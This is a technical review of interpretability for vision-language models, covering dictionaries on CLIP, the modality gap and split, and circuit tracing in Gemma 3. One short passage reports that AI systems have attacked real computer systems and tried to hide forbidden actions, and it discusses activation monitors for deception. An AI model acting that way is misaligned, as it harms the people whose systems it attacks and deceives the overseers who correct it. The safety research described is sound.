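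A university group can get enough computing power for this. Yang and colleagues used Delta, a supercomputer supported by the US National Science Foundation and the state of Illinois. They found the human labour harder. Experts had to inspect the features, decide which ones had similar functions and group them into a simpler circuit. Many visual features were near-duplicates, which added to the work. Automatic labelling might have saved time, but the researchers considered current methods too expensive.

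### Which public tools cover images or many languages?

Researchers can use a public dictionary instead of training their own, but two of the main collections cover only text. One is Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models, even though most of those models also accept images. The other is Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts only text.

Yang et al. have released their models and code, so Gemma 3 4B now has public transcoders trained on images. Liao et al. and Harrasse et al. each trained their own tools.

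Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) say in *Prisma* that a lack of accessible software and pre-trained weights has held back interpretability research on vision models. Their toolkit, also called Prisma, began as an adaptation of TransformerLens, a widely used library for examining text models. Its first version supported ordinary image transformers, a small version of CLIP and a video model, and included nine tiny image networks for researchers to practise on.

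Researchers may also be able to reuse dictionaries from text models. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to CLIP and two other image networks, I-JEPA and DINOv2, which were trained on images without captions. For each image, the researchers checked whether the most strongly activating visual token changed between layers. They found an average of about eight or nine different tokens per image in I-JEPA and DINOv2, and concluded that these networks activate more concepts per image. That conclusion is uncertain because a single object, such as a dog, can cover several visual tokens. Text dictionaries may also lack features for purely visual properties.

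### Do images need methods of their own?

In 2024, Joseph and Nanda argued that researchers should build a field of multimodal interpretability. New models such as Gemini and Claude 3 could read images, but interpretability research was less advanced for anything other than language, and Joseph and Nanda thought safety work had to keep up with the models. They acknowledged that many methods developed for text models would also work on image models, since both are transformers.

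Some methods depend on the order of text. In a typical language model, each position can draw only on earlier positions, so information flows in one direction. In most image transformers, every patch can draw on every other patch, so it can be unclear which way information is moving. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token in text and copy what came after it. It's unclear what the equivalent would be in an image, which has no "earlier" or "after".

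Sceptics thought that studying other modalities was a reasonable way to diversify but not a priority. They argued that interpretability had yet to prove useful even for text, and they saw no reason to expect that methods that solved the problem for text would fail on images. Sharkey and colleagues provide some support for both points. They wrote in 2025 that the field had produced few tools that people use to make state-of-the-art systems safer, and they cited methods that had transferred from transformers to some state space models, which process sequences differently.

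Studying image models may also be a better way to learn about neural networks in general than studying language models. Image models can be much smaller than language models of comparable ability. Researchers can also render a scene from a 3D model and know exactly what the right output is, whereas nobody knows the ideal probability for every possible next word. People have names for only some of what they see in a picture, so researchers may be less tempted to look only for familiar concepts.

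Cammarata's work on neurons is a possible example. It began with InceptionV1, an older image network whose last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change to the model's size or training data. Cammarata then applies the same approach to language models. If Cammarata is right, later image models helped to disprove the view, which InceptionV1 had encouraged, that networks are too tangled to interpret neuron by neuron.

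The Gemma 3 study suggests that the sceptics were mostly right about the methods for tracing circuits. Yang and colleagues used transcoders, attribution graphs and steering much as researchers do for text, though they had to adapt the graphs because Gemma 3's visual tokens can attend to one another in both directions. But Joseph and Nanda were right that images would be harder to interpret. Much of the extra work went into identifying what visual features represent, and many remained unclear.

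The case for new methods is weaker for other languages. Their text enters the model the same way English text does, so researchers can use existing methods unchanged. Researchers mainly need better data and people who can check the results.

A method developed on text may also work on images but produce different findings. Lin and colleagues describe experiments that disturb parts of a model to find where it stores information. In language models, these experiments showed that MLPs in the middle layers were crucial for recalling facts. In diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, visual concepts such as style were spread across many layers of the denoising network. Researchers therefore need to check whether a pattern found in English text also holds for images.

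Two of the leading interpretability teams have since changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solution would directly help advanced AI go well.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its long-term aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main goals are to detect misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues to do some basic research on how models think and generalise.

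Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and researchers need to understand why.

Anthropic's team built many of the field's dictionaries and circuit-tracing methods, so this change could lead to fewer new ones. But the new goals also give researchers a practical reason to study other modalities and languages. A monitor that checks a model's activations for signs of deception has to work when the model reads a screenshot or an email in Georgian. If developers trained the monitor only on English text, whether it works on those inputs depends on how much the model's features are shared across languages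 and modalities.

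## How joint image–text spaces split one concept into two features

A sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's embeddings usually learns one dog feature for images and another for text. This is surprising because CLIP is a joint embedding model, trained to pull each image's embedding towards that of its caption, which should make it more likely than other models to use a single feature for both. Researchers disagree about whether CLIP itself represents the concept in two ways or the autoencoder splits a single representation.

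### The modality gap

In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Liang, Zhang and colleagues coined the term "modality gap" for the separation between image and text vectors, and proposed two causes. First, a deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so CLIP's image and text networks start with separate cones. Second, training keeps the cones some distance apart.

The loss function helps to explain why training doesn't close the gap. For matching each image with its caption, it is

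$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vectors of an image and its caption, *N* is the number of pairs in the batch, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest wrong captions. For each image, only the differences between caption scores affect this loss. Adding the same component *g* to every caption vector changes each score for image *i* by $x_i \cdot g$, and these extra terms cancel in the fraction. The other half of the loss matches each caption with its image, and the extra terms cancel there too if $x_i \cdot g$ is the same for every image. A constant offset between image and text vectors therefore does little harm, and CLIP can rank the right caption first even when all captions are far from all images.

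Later work disputes what causes the modality gap. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, simulated an ideal case without the causes that earlier work had proposed, and the gap remained at the end of training. They attribute the gap to contrastive training itself and prefer the name "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including mismatched pairs, too little training and biased training data. CLIP-style models still often have a pronounced gap, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026).

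Closing the gap after training may not improve a model. Liang and colleagues found that changing the gap's width could make CLIP more accurate and fairer. But *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reports that shifting one modality towards the other, or removing the few dimensions that contribute most to the gap, may make a model perform worse.

### The modality split

The modality split concerns how a dictionary decomposes image and text vectors, unlike the modality gap, which is about where the whole vectors lie. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) defines the extreme case, calling a dictionary modality-split if an image vector and a text vector never activate a common feature. The active features of a photograph and its caption would then have a Jaccard overlap of zero, even though CLIP places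 the two vectors close together.

A gap between image and text vectors doesn't necessarily split concepts into two features. If every vector were a sum of concept vectors shared by both modalities, plus a fixed offset for its own modality, a dictionary could use one entry for each offset and one shared entry for each concept. Concepts could also split without a gap, if the image and text vectors had the same centre but "dog" pointed in a different direction in each modality.

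Papadimitriou and colleagues found that real dictionaries come close to the extreme case. They trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 vectors from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, using CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. In all four models, the modality scores cluster near 0 and 1, and they cluster much more strongly when features are weighted by activity. The split is therefore strongest among features that reliably reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary, such as "red" or "two women", and isn't confined to rare features such as "yaks", which appear in some training runs but not others.

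They then tested whether the directions of single-modality features distinguish images from text, by projecting image and text vectors onto each direction and measuring how accurately the projections separated the two. An accuracy of 1 means that the direction is aligned with modality, and 0.5 means that it is perpendicular to it. Many of the most active features separated images from text very well, but a substantial number scored close to chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. These low-scoring features fire almost exclusively on one modality, although their directions carry hardly any information about modality.

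They attribute the split to the cut-off that makes the autoencoder sparse. An entry counts as active only if its score is among the highest, and scores can be systematically higher in one modality. Suppose a dog entry scores about 0.30 on photographs of dogs, 0.24 on captions about dogs and 0.05 on everything else, and the cut-off is 0.27. The entry is then active on every dog photograph and on no caption, even though its score separates dog captions from other captions. Another entry has to represent "dog" in the captions. In this example the model has one dog direction, and the autoencoder alone causes the split.

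### Are the image and text directions the same?

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the model also contributes to the split, because its image and text directions for the same concept differ. They trained one autoencoder on image vectors and a separate one on text vectors, so neither modality could influence the other's features. They then looked for an image feature and a text feature that tend to fire together on COCO photographs and their captions, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two features.

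In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2, pairs of features that fired together more consistently also tended to be closer in direction, but even pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more pointed in clearly different directions. For example, a pair of baseball features had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, and a pair for policemen had a correlation of 0.63 and a distance of 0.50. The larger versions of the four models gave similar results.

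Firing together is only indirect evidence that two features represent the same concept, so Lee and colleagues also used COCO's human labels. They chose 65 object categories, each with at least 50 images containing the object and 50 captions mentioning it. For each category, they picked the image feature that best distinguished images with the object from images without it, and they picked a text feature the same way. They scored each feature by the probability that it is more active on a random example with the object than on a random one without it, counting ties as half.

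The mean cosine distance between a category's image and text features was 0.511, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.489, or an angle of about 61 degrees. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space like CLIP's usually have a cosine within 0.1 of zero, so the two features are clearly related but far from identical.

Some of this distance must be noise, since even two autoencoders trained on the same data learn somewhat different features. To measure this noise, Lee and colleagues trained two autoencoders per modality with different seeds and kept pairs of features with a correlation of at least 0.6.

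| Pairs compared | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Image features from two training runs | 0.168 |
| Text features from two training runs | 0.170 |
| Image features with text features | 0.560 |
| Image with text, both in the most stable 10% | 0.34 |
| Image with text, both in the most stable 5% | 0.27 |

Retraining moves a feature by about 0.17, and changing modality moves it by more than three times as much. For the most stable features, the distance between modalities halves to 0.27, so an average over all pairs exaggerates the difference for the best-measured concepts. These features still differ between modalities, and the 0.17 baseline is too high for them because stable features, by definition, barely move between runs.

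The drop from 0.56 to 0.27 may occur because stable features have less noise in their estimated directions, or because the model aligns them better. Lee and colleagues point out that in contrastive training, a concept adds to the similarity between an image and its caption in proportion to its average squared activation. Training should therefore align frequent, strong concepts more than rare ones. Since the most active features are also the most stable, at least in SigLIP 2, the stable subset could be both better measured and better aligned. If so, CLIP might use nearly the same direction for "dog" in images and text, but two quite different directions for "yak".

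### Why reconstruction favours two features

An entry in an ordinary sparse autoencoder has only one decoder vector. If "dog" has a unit vector φ in images and a different unit vector ψ in text, with cosine ρ between them, the autoencoder can give each its own entry and reconstruct both perfectly. Or it can use one entry with a compromise vector *w*. The best reconstruction of φ is then $(w \cdot \phi)\,w$, which leaves an error of $1 - (w \cdot \phi)^2$. The total error is smallest when *w* points halfway between the two:

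$$w = \frac{\phi + \psi}{\lVert \phi + \psi \rVert}, \qquad (w \cdot \phi)^2 = \frac{1+\rho}{2}, \qquad \text{error per modality} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

At the average cosine of 0.489 between the image and text directions, a single direction halfway between them loses (1 − 0.489)/2, or about 26%, of the feature's energy (its average squared activation) in each modality, for a combined 51%. Using the image direction for both would lose nothing for images but 1 − 0.489², or 76%, for text. In the most stable pairs, where the cosine distance is 0.27, the halfway direction loses 13.5% in each modality.

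Training that rewards only accurate reconstruction will therefore give one concept separate image and text entries whenever the dictionary is large enough. Lee and colleagues prove this for very sparse data and a dictionary with at least twice as many entries as concepts. A smaller dictionary wouldn't reliably prevent this split. Some directions would have to share an entry, but the loss groups directions by how close they are, regardless of meaning. The text features for "dog" and "wolf" might merge before the text and image features for "dog" did.

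The 26% figure assumes that only one entry is active at a time. Real autoencoders use several, and a second entry could supply what the first one misses. Once the compromise entry's contribution is subtracted, the remainder for images points along φ − ψ and the remainder for text points the opposite way. If φ − ψ were roughly the same for every concept, two extra entries, one for "image" and one for "text", could supply the remainder for all concepts.

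This would happen if each feature consisted of a shared part plus a fixed amount of the modality offset. A shared part of length 0.86 and an offset of length 0.51, with opposite signs for images and text, give the observed cosine of 0.489. The cosine distance of 0.511 would then mostly reflect the modality gap. However, the bias terms in the two autoencoders should absorb most of a constant offset, which counts against this explanation. Removing the modality direction from every decoder vector and measuring the distances again would test it directly.

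Lee and colleagues also prove that any modality gap implies different image and text directions for at least one concept. This result is weak because it guarantees only one such concept and assumes that a caption expresses exactly the same concepts as its image, at the same strengths. They define a gap as any average cosine below 1 between images and their captions, but real captions leave things out, which would lower the cosine even if every direction were shared.

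### A test with known directions

Nobody knows the true features of real models, so Lee and colleagues built artificial data with known features. The data had 1,024 concepts shared by images and text, another 512 that appeared only in images, and another 512 that appeared only in text, all in a space of 256 dimensions. Each concept had a 1% chance of being active in a given image–text pair. For the shared concepts, they set the distance between the image and text directions. They then compared a single autoencoder for both modalities, which had 8,192 entries, to two separate autoencoders with 4,096 entries each.

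When the directions were identical, the single autoencoder did better than the separate ones because it could use one entry for both. When they were close but not identical, it tended to merge them into one entry, which worsened both its reconstructions and its estimates of the true directions. The separate autoencoders didn't have this problem. A shared dictionary can therefore merge two directions that the model keeps apart, as well as split a concept that the model represents once.

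The test favours separate autoencoders in one respect, because each artificial "image" and its "caption" contained exactly the same shared concepts at the same strengths. That makes it easy to match features afterwards by seeing which ones fire together. Matching would be harder with real captions, which often omit details such as a dog in the corner of a photograph.

### Training the dictionary to share

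One remedy for the split is to change the training objective so that an image and its caption activate the same entries. Kaushik and colleagues add a group-sparse penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}} = \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

where $z_i$ and $w_i$ are the activations of entry *i* on the image and the caption. If "dog" has a strength of 0.5 in both, two separate entries cost 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while one shared entry costs √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. They also block the same random set of entries for both members of a pair during training, which forces both to choose from the entries that remain.

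To measure sharing, they used the sparse activations to classify images. The system compares an image's activations with those of each class name and picks the closest, which works only if images and words activate common entries. Accuracy therefore also indicates how complete the split is. A standard autoencoder on CLIP still reached 65.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, so its dictionary must have had a fair number of useful shared entries. The penalty and the blocking together raised this to 84.2%, compared with 91.6% for CLIP's original vectors. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the gain was smaller, from 30.3% to 37.3%, while the original vectors scored 68.6%.

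In CLAP, a model that embeds audio and text together, the penalty alone raised accuracy at recognising musical genres from 37.6% to 70.5%, compared with 71.0% for the original vectors. On this task at least, forcing the two modalities to share entries seems to have lost very little of the original vectors' accuracy.

To support their method, Kaushik and colleagues prove that if a split dictionary can represent a set of matching pairs, then another dictionary exists in which both members of every pair share at least one active entry. They conclude that the split comes partly from how researchers train autoencoders. But the dictionary in their theorem needs one extra entry for each pair. For the 2.8 million pairs that Lee and colleagues used, a dictionary of 8,192 entries would grow to more than 2.8 million. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a dictionary of practical size could share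 entries between images and text.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, start from a different assumption, which they call Iso-Energy: a concept shared by images and text should have the same average squared activation in both. Their loss rewards similarity between the activations of an image and those of its caption, with a weight of about 0.0001. This is meant to break ties in favour of shared features without forcing unrelated ones together.

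Lee and colleagues worked out what both losses do to a single concept. The Iso-Energy loss leaves the two directions in separate entries until its weight passes a threshold:

$$\lambda^\star = \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

Above the threshold, the two features merge into the compromise vector, which leaves a squared reconstruction error of (1 − ρ)/2 in each modality. For a cosine of 0.489, the threshold is 0.69. The group-sparse penalty has a similar threshold at 0.66 and a second one at 1.22, in units that depend on how strongly the concept activates. Above the second, the autoencoder minimizes its loss by not representing the concept at all. Results on artificial data with directions 0.5 apart supported this analysis. A heavier Iso-Energy loss improved the match between images and text but made the recovered directions less accurate, and a heavy enough group-sparse penalty worsened both.

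These thresholds may explain why a weight of 0.0001 does so little harm. A loss with such a small weight probably merges only directions that are already nearly the same. Dhimoïla and colleagues scale activations differently, though, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

### Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards

If one entry can't hold two directions without losing accuracy, the alternative is to use separate dictionaries for images and text and pair their entries later. Lee and colleagues compute the correlation between every image feature and every text feature over the training pairs. They then use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and renumber the text features to match. Renumbering doesn't change the features' directions, so the reconstructions stay as good as before.

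They compared this with the other methods on CLIP, with the same total number of parameters for each. Recall@1 is the percentage of images for which the correct caption ranks first. The last column shows the number of COCO categories, out of 65, for which the best image feature and the best text feature were the same entry or a matched pair.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Image-to-text Recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Categories matched |
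|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1 | 15.7 | 16 |
| Shared SAE with Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 18 |
| Shared SAE with group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 26.6 | 5 |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.1 | – |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0 | 25.1 | 29 |

Matching afterwards more than doubles the shared autoencoder's retrieval score, with no loss in reconstruction. The group-sparse penalty does slightly better on ImageNet but reconstructs worse, and it comes last by a clear margin on matched categories. A dictionary can therefore be good at connecting images with class names even if almost none of its entries is the best detector of the same category, such as dogs, in both modalities, because classification can combine many weakly related entries. The last column is more relevant for someone looking for a shared dog feature.

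Lee and colleagues added the Iso-Energy loss to an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Dhimoïla and colleagues had designed it for a different kind of autoencoder, so the Iso-Energy result in the table isn't a test of their full method.

The advantage of separate dictionaries also shrinks in larger models:

| Model | Recall@1, shared SAE | Recall@1, matched SAEs | ImageNet, shared SAE | ImageNet, matched SAEs |
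|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 6.1 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 8.9 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 29.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 18.2 | 22.6 | 38.9 | 35.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.5 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 42.4 |

In OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the larger network, the retrieval scores differ by no more than the variation between runs, and the shared autoencoder scores much higher on ImageNet. If different directions were the main obstacle to sharing, the shared autoencoder should do poorly in the large models too, because the directions also differ there. Something else must be helping it, perhaps a larger number of well-aligned common concepts.

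One-to-one matching may also be too strict. In a single run, Lee and colleagues replaced it with orthogonal Procrustes alignment, a rotation that can mix several features, and Recall@1 rose from 18.7 to 25.5. That fits Papadimitriou and colleagues' finding that an image feature for surfboards was linked to a cluster of related text features. If image and text features divide up concepts differently, no pairing of single features can be complete. The rotation helps with retrieval, but it doesn't give interpretability researchers the list of corresponding individual features they want.

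### Matching pursuit

An ordinary autoencoder scores all its entries against the full vector at once. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces an autoencoder that works in steps, using an older algorithm called matching pursuit. It finds the entry that best fits the vector, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats this on what is left.

Selecting dictionary entries one at a time, rather than all at once, makes a difference when one component dominates. Suppose a photograph's vector is 0.8 times an "image" direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular "dog" direction. The dictionary also has an entry for photographs of kitchens, which has a cosine of 0.8 with the "image" direction and is perpendicular to the "dog" direction. Scored against the full vector, the kitchen entry gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the dog entry gets 0.60. A method that keeps only a few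 top-scoring entries would include the kitchen entry and might leave out the dog entry. Matching pursuit picks the "image" direction first, with a score of 0.8, and subtracts that component from the vector. The kitchen entry's score then drops to zero, and matching pursuit picks the dog entry next. On a caption, the same steps would remove the "text" direction and then pick the same dog entry.

Costa and colleagues found that ordinary autoencoders on CLIP gave modality scores bunched at the two extremes, as in earlier work. Matching pursuit gave a much flatter distribution, with many features in the middle. Results for SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 were similar. Costa and colleagues suggest, as illustrated above, that once the early steps have accounted for modality, the remainder is closer to the content that images and text share, but they don't test this separately.

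The extra sharing didn't reduce accuracy. On image vectors from four models, including CLIP and SigLIP, matching pursuit reconstructed better than the other autoencoders with the same number of active features. This doesn't contradict the 26% penalty for a compromise direction, because later steps can correct earlier errors. A modality score near one half still doesn't establish that a feature means the same thing in images and text.

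Dhimoïla and colleagues used matching pursuit with their Iso-Energy loss to train dictionaries on a million vectors from each of six CLIP-style models. Most features were active in both modalities. A handful of very strong features were active in only one, and these behaved like the constant offsets described earlier. When they deleted all the single-modality features, the image and text vectors merged into one region, and retrieval hardly suffered in most of the models. The exception was the smaller CLIP, in which recall fell by 0.125. Shifting the image and text averages together, as in earlier attempts to close the gap, left the two groups of vectors clearly separate.

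They also measured how much shared features contributed to the similarity between an image and its caption, relative to single-modality features. Adding the Iso-Energy loss raised this ratio thirteenfold in the smaller CLIP, from 0.33 to 4.2, and by between 1.6 and 4 times in the other five models. In four of the six models, matching pursuit without the loss already gave a ratio above 1, meaning that shared features contributed more than single-modality ones.

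### One entry with two directions

Modalities can share a dictionary entry without sharing a direction if the entry has a separate decoder vector for each modality. This design comes from work on dictionaries that serve several models at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. In Universal SAEs, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch of data, and every model has to reconstruct its own activations from the result. In SPARC, all the models encode the data, and the entries with the highest scores summed across models become active for every model.

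Choosing entries jointly can make the models look more alike than they are. Ognev and colleagues trained both designs on four language models of about a billion parameters. With joint selection, SPARC explained 73% of the variance in the models' activations. With separate selection for each model, this fell to 61%, and the figure for Gemma 3 fell from 63% to 25%. The same problem would arise with images and captions, because if the caption helps determine which entries are active for the image, the two will share entries regardless of how the model represents them.

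SharedSAE lets a single model choose alone half the time during training. With one model choosing, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 83% for autoencoders dedicated to each model. Its features correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as features from separate autoencoders that were matched afterwards.

Lee and colleagues found instead that matching afterwards works better than training together. A difference in decoder vectors could explain the conflicting results. The shared autoencoders in Lee and colleagues' comparison had one decoder vector per entry, while SharedSAE gives each entry a separate one for each model. But the four language models all read the same text, so their activations should correspond more closely than those for a photograph and a caption. Whether SharedSAE would work as well between modalities is still an open question.

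*SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tries something similar with images and text. It connects an independently trained image network and language model using one sparse encoder with separate decoders. An additional loss encourages each entry in the sparse code to be active on the same examples in both modalities. The combined system wrote better captions and mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the image than systems with simpler connections. This shows the approach is useful, but captioning scores don't measure whether each entry has the same meaning for both models.

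### Does the split lie in the model or in the dictionary?

The best evidence that the dictionary is at least partly responsible for the split is that the split depends on which autoencoder researchers use. With the same CLIP vectors, an ordinary autoencoder produces mostly single-modality features, while one that uses matching pursuit produces many shared ones.

Dhimoïla and colleagues found further evidence using artificial data that imitated CLIP's similarity statistics. When the shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities, an autoencoder without their loss failed to recover them. It scored 0.29 for matching the true pattern of activity, compared with 0.52 with the loss. When the directions differed, both versions scored about 0.82. So an autoencoder can miss shared features that exist, and the loss doesn't seem to create false ones.

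This result conflicts with the other artificial test, in which an ordinary shared autoencoder did well with identical directions. The two tests used different kinds of autoencoder and different data, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Even with the loss, 0.52 is not a good score. Until someone runs both methods on both datasets, we can't tell from the artificial results how often the dictionary causes the splits seen in real data.

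The best evidence against the model is the comparison between 0.56 and 0.17. If CLIP used the same direction for a concept in both modalities, features from separate image and text autoencoders should differ about as much as features from two runs on the same modality, but they differ far more. The success of deleting single-modality features doesn't refute this, because Dhimoïla and colleagues worked with reconstructed vectors, which omit 12% to 26% of the variance. The omitted part could contain differences in direction.

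But 0.17 is the right baseline only if the matched features represent the same concept, and the evidence that they do is mostly that they activate together. Surfboards and waves often appear in the same photographs and captions. Matching could therefore pair an image feature for surfboards with a text feature for waves, and the distance between them would not show how CLIP represents either concept. This is less of a problem when comparing two runs on the same images, because both autoencoders see exactly the same input. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that matching by co-activation may become less accurate when images and captions correspond only loosely.

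The test with COCO labels avoids part of the problem, and its distance of 0.511 is not much lower. However, it can pick the wrong feature, since the one that best detects surfboards in photographs might actually be a feature for surf. Matching by co-activation reproduced the label-based pairs for only 29 of the 65 categories. For the other 36, either at least one method missed the best counterpart or there was no single best counterpart.

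A fairer baseline would compare two different captions of the same photograph, with a separate text autoencoder for each set of captions. The two captions differ in detail, as a photograph and its caption do, but both are text. If features matched this way were also about 0.5 apart, most of the distance between image and text features would come from loose matching. If they were 0.2 apart, most of it would come from the model.

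Present evidence suggests that both the model and the autoencoder contribute to the split. CLIP seems to use related but different directions for many concepts in images and text, with the smallest differences for the most stable features. An ordinary autoencoder then turns this partial difference into two separate features, because each dictionary entry is either active or inactive. Counting the shared features in its dictionary therefore underestimates how much the model shares between images and text, by an amount that depends on the autoencoder.

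## Where images and text meet inside generative vision-language models

A generative vision-language model, unlike CLIP, processes images and words in the same layers, so it could turn a picture of a dog into its representation of the word "dog" at any of those layers. For Google's Gemma 3 models alone, published estimates of where this happens range from the first layer to about layer 20 of 34. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers compare individual features, while others compare whole vectors or the parts of the model that carry out a task.

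### From a photograph of Mars to the word "Mars"

The layer 20 figure comes from Yang and colleagues, who traced circuits in Gemma 3 4B. They replaced each of its 34 MLPs with a transcoder of about 164,000 features, with at most 48 active on each token. They gave this model a photograph of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet" and computed an attribution graph. After pruning, these graphs usually contain fewer than 2,000 features. Experts grouped the features by function, and the researchers then added up the links between groups to get a simplified circuit.

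In the Mars circuit, visual features for planets in general feed into more specific ones. These lead to a joint feature that is active on both pictures of Mars and the word "Mars", and that contributes most to the answer "Mars". Joint features appeared only from around layer 20, and most features in earlier layers responded only to images or only to text. Simple content may be an exception, since a picture of a sum activated features for numerals in the lower layers.

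To test the circuit, the researchers ran the same prompt with a photograph of Earth and noted which visual features became active. In the Mars run, they then suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and switched on those for Earth. Later features and the final answer changed to Earth. The visual features therefore affect the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the model also uses them for text, because both sets came from photographs. To test whether images and text share features, the researchers could take Earth features from a text prompt, such as "the third planet from the Sun", and switch them on in the Mars run. The researchers also intervened in the replacement model, not in the original.

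Yang and colleagues found some features that link things by appearance and others that link them by name. A photograph of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, probably because the animals look alike. It also activated a feature for sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers, which look nothing like otters but have "sea" in their names. In the Mars circuit, planet features activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the photograph contained neither. The researchers interpret this as a purely visual association, but it could equally well come from text, because people often write about planets and spacecraft together.

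### Five fingers instead of six

The same method partly explains a well-known error. When given an image of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", Gemma 3 4B answers 5. It scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits such as 1 or 7. Yang and colleagues found a direct path from the image, through features that combine the look of a hand with the number five, to the answer "5". The model appears to recognise a hand and give the usual number of fingers instead of counting them.

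The model can do some visual counting, because other images activated features for groups of three objects. But the graph for the six-fingered hand contained no feature for six. The researchers suggest that the image encoder may represent the extra finger too weakly, or that the language model may ignore it. The transcoders may also have failed to learn a feature for six that the model does have. One test would be to train a simple classifier to distinguish five-fingered from six-fingered hands using only the 256 visual tokens. If the classifier succeeded, the information must have reached the language model.

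Arithmetic on images was also hard to interpret. When the input was a picture of "1 + 2", middle layers contained visual features for "3", which suggests the model does some of the sum with visual features. Higher layers contained features for mathematical operations in general, which might do the sum instead. The researchers couldn't reliably tell features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result.

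This evidence covers only one model and is mostly qualitative. Yang and colleagues judged the interventions by inspection and don't give success rates. Their estimate of "around layer 20" describes the hand-drawn circuits and isn't based on a count of joint features in each layer.

### The same task in pictures and in text

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) investigated why vision-language models do better on a question about text than on the same question about an image. They wrote a text version and an image version of five tasks: counting objects, doing arithmetic with two numbers, naming an object's colour from its position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. In the counting task, for example, the model either reads a list of objects or sees a picture of them, and then answers the same question.

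They looked for the circuit behind each version in Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B. Here a circuit is a set of attention heads and MLP neurons, each at a particular position in the prompt. The researchers estimated how much each component affected the answer, then kept adding the most important ones until the circuit was faithful enough to the whole model:

$$F = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full}} - \text{LD}_{\text{none}}}$$

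LD is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. To measure it for a circuit, the researchers give every component outside the circuit the activation it had on a different prompt. "None" means they do this to every component. If LD is 5 for the full model, 0 for none and 4 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.8, the threshold they used. On average, the text circuits needed 7% of the components and the image circuits 15%.

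The researchers then measured the Jaccard overlap between the two circuits for each task and corrected it for the overlap expected between random circuits of the same sizes. They also swapped parts of the circuits, for example by running the text version of a task with the question-reading components from the image circuit.

| Part of the prompt | Overlap between circuits | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|
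| The image, or the text that replaces it | Close to 0 | Large loss of faithfulness |
| The question | 12% | Little effect |
| The last position, where the model answers | 38% | Little effect |

The overall overlap was 18%. The low overlap for the question is surprising, because its words are identical in both versions. The components that handle the question are mostly different units, but they have the same position in the circuit and seem to have the same effect, since swapping them makes little difference.

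The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size. With 7% of the components in one circuit and 15% in the other, the overlap can't exceed 7/15, or 47%, and correcting for chance doesn't remove this limit. The size difference probably matters less for the question and the answer, where both versions have about the same number of tokens.

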